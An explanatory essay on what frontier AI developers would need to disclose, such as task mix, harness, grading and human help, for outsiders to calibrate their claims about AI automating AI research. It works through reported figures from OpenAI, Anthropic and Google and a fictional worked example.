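# What AI developers would have to disclose for outsiders to calibrate claims about AI doing AI research

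## What does it mean to calibrate a developer's claim from outside?

AI research work is the research and engineering that goes into building AI models, including choosing what to try, writing and debugging code, running and monitoring training, and interpreting the results. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use their models for part of this work and publish figures on how well the models do it. These figures are based on tasks, logs and staff reports that outsiders cannot see. Outsiders do have scores on public tests, but there is no known rule for converting those scores into figures for a company's own work. Calibrating a developer's claim means estimating such a rule and its likely error.

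AI research includes many kinds of work. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time, while research engineers write the code for the experiments, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a finer list of over sixty tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Definitions of AI research also differ. Toner and colleagues count only work that improves what AI systems can do, including the design of better hardware, while Chan, Padarath and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), count safety and security research as well. A percentage of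 "our research" therefore depends on which work the company counts.

### Why developers measure this work, and why the tasks stay secret

Developers have safety as well as commercial reasons to measure how much of their research AI can do. Toner and colleagues argue that if AI speeds up its own development, people inside the companies will understand and control less of the process, and everyone else will have less time to respond to the results. Some companies' safety rules cover automated research, and Anthropic's include an early warning threshold for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but disagreed about the threshold, saying it was plausible that the models had already crossed it. OpenAI aims to have an automated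 AI researcher by March 2028, and argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that companies should have to track their progress publicly.

The tasks stay secret because they consist of the company's private code, unreleased models and untried ideas. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions make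 METR's work harder to check.

A company that published its internal tasks would also spoil them as a test. Chan and colleagues point out that tasks from public sources can leak into a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memorization.

These are good reasons to withhold the content of a task, but weaker reasons to withhold figures such as the number of tasks, how long each would take a person, and how many attempts the model had. To calibrate a claim, outsiders need these figures more often than the content. According to Toner and colleagues, outsiders now depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases for both.

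### Four kinds of internal claim

An internal result is any figure a developer reports about AI performance on its own non-public tasks, logs or staff work. A public score is a model's result on tasks that outsiders can inspect or run. Developers report four kinds of internal results, and a public score is much better evidence for some kinds than for others.

The simplest claim is a score on an internal test set. The developer writes a fixed set of tasks modelled on its own work and reports the fraction that a model completes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists internal AI research test suites among the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A public score is also the fraction of fixed tasks completed under fixed conditions, so converting between the two scores only has to account for differences in the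 tasks and conditions.

A success rate on staff requests is also a fraction of tasks, but the set of tasks isn't fixed. OpenAI looks at what its researchers ask coding agents to do each day, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the tools improve. OpenAI has warned that part of the rise in its success rates may come from such changes, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026). The rate can rise even if the model hasn't improved, or stay flat while researchers delegate harder work.

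Developers also make claims about the share of work that AI does. The best known is Anthropic's, in The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Epoch AI's task list offers another form of the claim, a rating for each task from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). To infer a share of work from a public score, an outsider has to make assumptions about how much staff delegate to the model and how work is measured, for example in lines of code, hours or decisions. A model that succeeds on fewer than half of its attempts can still write nearly all of a company's code if staff keep sending it back until the code works, while a better model can write very little if staff don't trust it.

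Speed-up of research is the furthest removed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI accelerates AI development, and the arithmetic of bottlenecks explains much of the difficulty. If coding takes a share *p* of a team's time and AI makes coding *s* times as fast, the team as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The factor is 1.8 when *p* is one half and *s* is ten, and it cannot exceed 2 even if coding is instant. This is Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into it, with human review becoming the slow step as Claude writes more code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's figures for code output, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling. The formula holds only if the team keeps doing the same mix of work, and that mix may well change when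 code is easy to produce.

METR's autumn assessment shows how large the gap can be between help with individual tasks and faster overall progress. Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times its unaided level, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures measure different things and may both be right. The 12 also comes from informal polls and interviews, which METR has reason to treat with care. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-judged answers to such questions. An outside test of whole research projects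 points lower still. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt reached 15% of the human technique's gain, though a model that fails this test can still save its users many hours a week.

### Calibrating, re-running and auditing

A score depends on both the model and the conditions of the run. The harness is the software around the model during a task: its prompts, tools and memory, its limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the number of attempts it gets. The grader, which may be a set of automatic tests, a person or another model, decides whether the model did the task. The usual measure of a task's size is human time, meaning how long a skilled person would need. This measure is less precise than it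 sounds. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its test suite and had estimated the rest.

Suppose a fictional developer, Larch, announces a model that scores 79% on a public set of AI research tasks. Larch says the same model succeeds 45% of the time on the company's internal tasks, which is 34 points lower, and publishes nothing else.

Calibration looks for a function *f* such that

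internal result = *f*(public score) + error,

with a stated range for the error. Someone who had *f* could take the public score of Larch's next model and give a band for its internal result, and the true figure would fall inside the band about as often as the stated confidence level requires.

Larch's pair of numbers fixes one point of *f* but doesn't determine its shape. If the next model scores 90% on the public set, an outsider who subtracts 34 points would expect 56% on the internal tasks. One who scales by 45/79 would expect 51%. A third, who assumes that internal tasks cut the odds of success (successes per failure) by a constant factor, would expect 66%. All three rules fit everything Larch has published, and outsiders can't estimate the error of any of them from a single pair.

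An outsider who re-runs the public set and gets 79% has confirmed the public score but learned nothing more about *f*. Similarly, an auditor who opens Larch's logs and counts 45 successes in every hundred tasks has confirmed only that Larch reported honestly. The nearest real case is METR's work at Anthropic, where METR could compare the public risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A check like this is valuable because it can correct a claim, but it doesn't show outsiders how to interpret the next public score. Calibration, in turn, assumes that the developer's figures are honest, so if Larch's 45% is false, any *f* that an outsider fits to it will be wrong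 too.

### What could open a gap of 34 points

At least six things could lie behind Larch's numbers:

- Task mix: the internal set holds more of the kinds and lengths of task at which the model fails.
- Unfamiliar private code: the model met code like the public tasks in training and has never met Larch's own libraries.
- Harness: the model had better tools, more time or more attempts on the public set.
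- Grading: the public set's automatic tests pass work that Larch's researchers would reject.
- Human help: a person steers the model in one setting and leaves it alone in the other.
- Selective reporting: Larch shows the public set that flatters the model, or drops awkward internal cases from the count.

Most of these have some support in what developers and researchers report. In OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agents succeed about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code for inference (running finished models), so a change in the mix of tasks could change the average success rate considerably. On grading, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that looks complete can need substantial correction by people. Chan and colleagues list sensitivity to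 the harness among the known weaknesses of public tests, and they expect that companies with weak results may omit them. The case for unfamiliar code relies more on inference. Epoch AI observes that the public tests behind the best-known trend do not include tasks with a million lines of code and no clear criterion of success, but this observation does not separate the effect of private code from the effects of size and unclear goals.

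Several of the six could each produce Larch's gap alone. Grading could do it if the model's work passes automatic tests on 79 of every 100 tasks in both settings and Larch's researchers then send back 34 of the 79. The harness could do it if the model succeeds on 45% of single attempts in both settings but the public run counts a task as done when any of three attempts works. If the attempts are independent, the public score would be 1 − 0.55³, or 83%, which is more than enough to explain the gap. The mix of tasks could also do it if the model is equally good at each kind of task in both settings but the public set contains more short ones.

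An outsider would want to react differently to each of these. If the cause is grading, the model's public successes include a lot of work that a researcher could not use. If it is the number of attempts, Larch could close most of the gap right away by paying for more, as long as it can recognise the one that worked. If it is the mix of tasks, both figures are sound for the tasks they cover.

The causes can also offset one another. Human help usually raises the internal figure. If 15 of every 100 tasks succeeded only because Larch's researchers helped, the model's unaided rate is 30%, and the remaining causes have to account for 49 points instead of 34. The published gap is the net effect of six unknowns, which can't be separated using that figure alone, so a small gap would not prove that the public set resembles the internal work.

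To separate the causes, Larch would have to publish a comparison that varies one cause and holds the others fixed, or at least enough information for an outsider to correct for changes in the others.

| Possible cause | Disclosure that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Task mix | Number of tasks in each set by kind and human time, with the success rate for each group |
| Unfamiliar private code | Results on matched tasks, one version in public code and one in Larch's own, under the same harness and grader |
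| Harness | Tools, limits and attempts in both settings, and one set of tasks run under both harnesses |
| Grading | Verdicts of both graders on the same sample of finished work |
| Human help | Interventions per task, and the success rate with no intervention |
| Selective reporting | A full list of the test sets that Larch ran and of the cases that it excluded, with the rule for excluding them |

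Some of these entries are descriptions, which a company can publish with little effort if it is willing. Others are paired runs, which take work. An outsider can learn from a description that two harnesses differ, but finding out how many points apart their scores are requires running the same tasks under both.

Ramez Naam, an outsider, has already made this comparison with real figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses a general index of model capability to estimate the time horizon of current models, meaning the human time of tasks that they complete at a stated success rate, here 80%. His estimate is 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal results and 41 times the figure from Google's, and he concludes that the public charts badly mislead about real work. A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the ratio combines several of Larch's causes, some of which Naam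 acknowledges. He had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. His own estimate is an extrapolation from the index, with its own error. He also notes that METR's human times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time. If the companies' estimates refer to specialists, that difference alone could reduce the ratio of 33 to about 3. OpenAI's September report describes its measure as the estimated time "a human would take", without specifying that person's expertise.

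## What do developers now report about AI doing their research?

Most of what outsiders know about AI in frontier research comes from two companies. Anthropic published a long report in June 2026, OpenAI followed in September, and both have added figures since. Many of these figures lack details needed for calibration, such as the number of tasks, the harness and the amount of human help.

### OpenAI: agent use and success on staff requests

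By mid-August 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so this is about 25 agent-hours for each day a person works. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The ratio measures little more than how much researchers use agents. Eight hours of running time count the same whether the agent finishes a day's work or pursues a mistaken approach. Researchers can also raise the ratio by running more agents at once, as a growing number at OpenAI do.

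Spending figures have the same limit. According to OpenAI's November update, its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. A switch to more expensive models could explain some of that rise. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

OpenAI's success rates on staff requests are closer to a public score. An AI classifier judges the sessions and estimates how long each task would take a person. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also gives rates for some kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code for inference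 and serving.

It is harder to tell how much humans helped. In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a researcher had stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so the unaided success rate for that group was less than half the total rate. The November figures appear stricter, since OpenAI describes agents as completing the tasks on their own. If the 35% for the longer tasks instead included assisted work in the same proportion as before, the unaided rate would be under 17.5%. Interventions also vary in importance, since supplying a missing file path helps less than finding the bug.

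OpenAI's September charts exclude sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the success rates in either direction. For example, if a chart showed 45% success after the classifier had set aside 30 of every 100 sessions, the rate over all sessions could be anywhere from 31.5%, if every uncertain session failed, to 61.5%, if every one succeeded. The chart captions give the rule for excluding sessions but not the number excluded. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, where no test settles whether a session succeeded, so the published rates may mostly describe the research at OpenAI that is easier to test.

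In its chart of success over time, OpenAI also dropped any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This removes the noisiest points, but those that barely meet the cutoff are still imprecise. With 50 independent sessions and a success rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

The two posts also describe changes in how researchers work. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers now post fewer questions to one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for help with experiments. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's computing power and 40%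 of its headcount. These answers suggest that the agents are valuable to the people who use them, but there is no way to convert between the answers and a success rate.

### OpenAI's fixed test sets

OpenAI also tests its models on fixed sets of internal tasks and reports the scores in system cards, the documents on capability and safety that accompany its models. The system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes two such sets. The first uses pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from OpenAI staff. The model receives the code from before the change and a description of what the change should do, and its version must pass hidden tests that people wrote. The second set, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, has 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model receives the code and the run records and must diagnose what went wrong.

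These scores have a large advantage over the success rates on staff requests. The tasks stay the same from model to model, no researcher rescues a failing attempt, and the same card lists the model's scores on several public tests. An outsider can therefore compare each model's score on these tasks with its public test scores, as with Larch.

The research problems are too few to give precise scores. There are 20, so each is worth five percentage points. A model that solved two would score 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. Any conversion rule an outsider fitted to such scores would carry that uncertainty.

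### Anthropic: code, sessions and a speed test

Anthropic's claim that Claude writes over 80% of its code covers only production code. It is based on the share of lines merged in May 2026 that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Researchers write a lot of experimental code, so the more carefully measured figure may cover the less relevant part of the work.

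The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a staff poll, the median respondent reported about four times as much output. METR had already found a similar survey to be weak evidence. Engineers choose the goals and review the results in all of this work. Tom's Hardware reports that this was the main objection of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argued that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction and presented it as a system improving itself.

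Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's success rate covers sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% don't show that Anthropic's agents are better, because the companies calculate these figures differently. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups them by estimated human time, and an open-ended task can be short. OpenAI also removes doubtful cases from the count, whereas Anthropic seems to count them as failures, which would lower its rate. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can also move its rate in the short term.

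Anthropic's speed test avoids that problem because the task never changes. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code run 4 times as fast.

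The test ranks the models clearly and includes a human reference point, but the multiple is easy to misread. If the starting code took an hour, a threefold speed-up would cut that to 20 minutes and a 52-fold speed-up to just over one minute. The later model's multiple is about 17 times as large, but it saves only about 19 more minutes. Anthropic says that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training. The test also covers only one task, with a goal that people set in advance, and the report doesn't state any limits on time or tokens.

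### Anthropic: tests of research judgment

Two further results in the June report concern research judgment, which Anthropic regards as the main remaining human advantage. In one, the company searched real research sessions for moments when the researcher took a detour, and found 129. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%, each with a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

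The moments were ones where the human choice had room for improvement, so the model had an easier opponent than usual. As a check on the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. The overall win rate therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. If *w* is the share of moments at which they do, the rate for a model like Mythos Preview is roughly

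0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*).

This is 24% if researchers go wrong at one moment in ten, and reaches 50% only if they go wrong at about two in three. Anthropic does not report how often researchers go wrong (*w*), so outsiders can use the result to compare models but not to estimate how often Claude would choose better than a researcher in an ordinary week.

The other result comes from a complete AI safety project, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer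 cleanly to production-scale models. The agents' lead is impressive, but it comes from a single problem with an unusually clear measure of success.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic went from reporting separate examples to publishing an index that covers all its AI research work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three sets of figures for the public, alongside those on the oversight of agents and the division of computing power. The index rates work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less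 than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at level 5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from a sample of its own work records from July, including Slack messages, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level.

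Random error is small in a sample of 15,000 tasks, so the main doubts are about the ratings. The boundary between close direction and supervision is a matter of judgment, and most of the work falls near it. If 90% of the work is truly at level 3 or 4, and the evaluator wrongly rates one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, a reported level 4 share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 19%. An evaluator that was too strict would make the reported share too low. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks and publishing how often they agreed with Claude.

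The meaning of 26% also depends on how Anthropic weights the categories. If each of the 378 most detailed categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them, but those 98 might take up half of the staff's time or a twentieth of it. The index also varies with how much staff delegate, so a company that told its researchers to supervise more closely would lower its index without changing the model.

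Anthropic has since also estimated the speed of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's autumn assessment, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model, compared with METR's figure of about 1.9. Anthropic tracks capability with its own extended version of Epoch AI's public index, but scores on the two are not directly comparable, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised in early November that a report on the speed of progress inside the company would follow within weeks.

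### Pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published a measure of their models that they had previously kept private. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

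A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, all on the same internal dataset. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

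Both men want to use loss to help pace AI development, not to calibrate claims about research. Loss could fall faster because research is producing better models sooner or because the computing budget has grown. Kaplan also points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore do very different amounts of a researcher's work. To compare companies, outsiders would need losses on the same text, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

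The release weakens the argument that competition makes disclosure impossible. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind reports its models' results on RE-Bench, a public set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks that METR released in 2024. In each task, the model tries to improve on a working but poor solution. One task, much like Anthropic's speed test, is to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. The starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. METR also collected attempts by 61 human experts for comparison. The best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead at eight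 hours and well ahead at 32 hours.

Because RE-Bench's tasks are public, outsiders with access to a Google model can repeat the test, which they can't do with Anthropic's speed test. But to use a RE-Bench score to calibrate claims about AI doing AI research, they would also need the same model's result on Google's own research.

Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approve it. The figure covers all of Google, most of which does not build AI models, so readers can infer little from it about AI research work. It is also not directly comparable to Anthropic's 80%, which counts only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Google has also released some internal results, which Naam used for his ratio of 41. Meta and xAI do not appear to have published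 comparable figures for their own research.

### An outsider's conversion: Naam's 15 minutes

Naam inferred an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes from OpenAI's chart of success on staff requests. METR measured an 80% horizon about 12 times as long (3 hours 6 minutes) on its own tasks for a model from a different developer.

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check on the 15 minutes. METR's usual method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

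ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*,

where *r* is the success rate and *t* is the human time in hours. The October rates were 46% for two to four hours and 35% for four to eight. Placing each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.46. The line reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure, and 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes.

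The 80% horizon is fragile, however, because it is far from the lengths of the tasks used to calculate it. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, and if it had been 40%, about 2 minutes. The 50% horizon would move only between about 1 hour 48 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes under the same two changes. Success rates on short tasks would make the 80% estimate much more reliable.

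To treat the factor of 12 as a gap between public tests and real research, an outsider has to assume that the two horizons differ in nothing else. They differ in several other ways:

- METR tested one model, while OpenAI's staff used whichever of the company's models they had at the time. Some of the gap could be a difference between the models.
- METR bases its human times partly on people who did the tasks, while OpenAI's come from a classifier, and the two may assume different levels of expertise.
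- METR writes its tasks so that a model can complete them from the instructions, whereas staff requests include the ambiguous and unsolvable ones for which Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure.
- METR's models work alone. Any assisted successes in OpenAI's rates lengthen the internal horizon, so that the unaided one would be shorter still.

The public side of the comparison is uncertain too. METR's measured horizon gives a much smaller ratio than the 33 that Naam extrapolated, and newer models may already have passed a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

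Naam's reading is good evidence that a model with a time horizon of several hours on METR's tasks may not reliably complete requests of that length inside OpenAI. It doesn't give a factor that anyone could safely apply to the next model, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gap between the two results comes from the work itself.

### Which details are missing

The table shows what each developer has disclosed about its main figures, and the last column shows whether anything links the figure to a public score. OpenAI's fixed test sets have the closest link, because their system card also gives public scores for the same model. Developers' own models grade several of the other measures, including both success rates on staff work and the R&D Automation Index.

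| Figure | Source of tasks | Number of tasks | Harness | Grader | Human help | Tie to a public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays | Agent use by research staff | Not given | Coding agents, settings not given | None | Not given | None |
| OpenAI: success on staff requests | Researchers' daily requests | At least 50 sessions per point in the September trend chart, total not given | Coding agents, settings not given | AI classifier | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks in September's figures | None |
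| OpenAI: pull requests | Staff changes to OpenAI's code | Not given | Code tools, limits not given | Hidden tests | None during the run | Public scores in the same system card |
| OpenAI: OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Past research and engineering problems | 20 | Code and run records, limits not given | Not given | None during the run | Public scores in the same system card |
| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code | Production code | Not given | Not given | Attribution software | Engineers direct and review, amount not given | None |
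| Anthropic: session success | Claude Code sessions | Not given | Claude Code, settings not given | Claude | Sessions that needed correction don't count as successes | None |
| Anthropic: training-code speed-up | One optimisation exercise | 1 | Repeated edits and timed runs, limits not given | Timer and correctness checks | People set the goal | None, but has a human reference |
| Anthropic: next-step choices | Moments in research sessions | 129, plus 127 as a check | Session history up to the moment | Claude, with hindsight | None | None |
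| Anthropic: R&D Automation Index | Internal work records | About 15,000 | Whatever staff used | Claude | Part of the rating | Public rating scale, no test score |
| Google: 75% of new code | Code across the company | Not given | Not given | Not given | Engineers approve the code | None |
| Google DeepMind: RE-Bench | METR's public tasks | 7 in the full set | Google's choice | Automatic scoring | None during the run | Is a public score, with no internal result beside it |

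## What would outsiders need to know about the mix of internal tasks?

The same model can score very differently on two test sets because one has more long tasks. Outsiders can correct for this without seeing any internal tasks. They need the model's success rate on public tasks in each length range, which anyone can work out by running the public set, and the share of the developer's own work that falls in each range, which only the developer can supply.

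### Reweighting a public score

Larch's model scores 79% on the public set and 45% on the company's internal tasks. Suppose Larch now publishes how long its internal tasks would take a skilled person, and an outsider sorts the public tasks by the same measure.

| Human time | Success rate on public tasks | Share of public set | Share of Larch's internal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 90% | 60% | 20% |
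| 1–4 hours | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 4–16 hours | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The overall score is the sum of the groups' success rates *s*ᵢ, each multiplied by the group's share of tasks *w*ᵢ:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

With the public shares, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 79%. With Larch's shares, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 62%, which is about what the model would have scored on a public set with Larch's mix of task lengths. The difference in task lengths accounts for 17 of the 34 points between the two published scores. The other 17 must come from something else, such as the harness, the grading or unfamiliar code.

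Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies more on groups that the public set covers thinly. If the public set has *n*ᵢ tasks in each group, the variance of the reweighted score is roughly

Σ *w*ᵢ² *s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ.

With 100 public tasks, only ten of them longer than four hours, the 95% margin of error grows from about 7 points either way on the original 79% to about 14 on the 62%. The 17 unexplained points are barely larger than that margin. Adding forty long tasks to the public set would reduce the margin to about 9 points, so a developer that publishes its mix also helps public test writers decide which tasks to add.

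### When success differs within a group

The 62% estimate is based on the assumption that, within each group, the model succeeds equally often in both settings. Larch could test this by publishing its internal success rates for the same groups. If those rates were 75%, 50% and 25%, the overall rate for the internal mix would be 45%, and the assumption would be wrong by 15 to 20 points in every group. Averaged over the internal mix, those differences account for the 17 points that length doesn't explain.

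The size of the length effect depends somewhat on whose success rates the outsider uses. Applying Larch's internal rates to the public mix gives 62.5%, so length accounts for 17.5 points instead of 17. The difference can be much larger. If Larch's internal rates were 90%, 45% and 22.5%, its internal score would still be 45%, but length would account for about 25 points. An outsider who has both sets of rates should report both answers.

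The assumption can fail because each group covers too wide a range of task lengths. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to estimate time horizons to the public rates for the two longer groups gives a success rate of about 50% for five-hour tasks and 29% for 14-hour tasks. If the long public tasks typically take eight hours and Larch's typically take 14, Larch's will have a lower success rate even if nothing else differs, and the prediction drops by about 4.5 points.

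It can also fail because the two sides measure human time differently. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR timed hired programmers on some of its tasks and found, for example, that writing custom code to speed up a trading tool takes about eight hours. OpenAI uses a classifier to estimate the times. If Larch's classifier overestimates, so that half the tasks in its longest group would really take a person one to four hours, the true mix is 20/60/20 and the prediction rises to 68%. Length would then explain 11 points instead of 17. Larch could check its classifier by timing staff on a small random sample of tasks.

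Even with accurate times, success at a given length depends heavily on how people use the model. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how customers use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that in Claude.ai conversations, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. For requests through the programming interface, which mostly come from businesses, the figure was 3.5 hours. On METR's tests, it was about two hours. Claude.ai users can break a long task into steps and correct Claude as it goes, and they probably avoid tasks they expect it to fail. An outsider who applied METR's success rates to Claude.ai tasks of the same length would therefore predict far too many failures. Staff at an AI company also break up, correct and select the work they give to agents. Outsiders can start by assuming equal success within groups of tasks, but the developer should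 publish its internal success rates so that they can test this assumption.

### A table of kinds and lengths

Tasks also differ in kind, and a model may be much better at some kinds than at others. If Larch published one breakdown of its tasks by kind and another by length, outsiders still would not know how long the tasks of each kind were. Suppose there are only two kinds, engineering and research, and two lengths, short and long. In both of the mixes below, half the tasks are engineering and half are short.

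| Task group | Success rate on public tasks | Mix A | Mix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short engineering | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Long engineering | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Short research | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Long research | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Predicted internal score | | 59% | 71% |

Someone with only the two lists could not distinguish mix A from mix B, and more extreme mixes that fit both lists would give overall success rates anywhere from 55% to 75%. Separate lists are enough only if extra length lowers the model's success rate by the same number of points in every kind of work. Here it lowers the rate by 20 points in engineering and 60 in research. OpenAI's success rates for different kinds of work range from 25% to 79%, and some of that variation may be due to differences in task length.

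A useful disclosure would therefore contain:

- the number of tasks for each combination of kind and human time, with the internal success rate
- the size of the codebase that each group of tasks involves
- the share of each group for which someone can check whether the model succeeded, and how they check
- how the company chose the tasks, including the dates, the teams and what it counts as one task
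- what the company left out, with the number of cases and the reason

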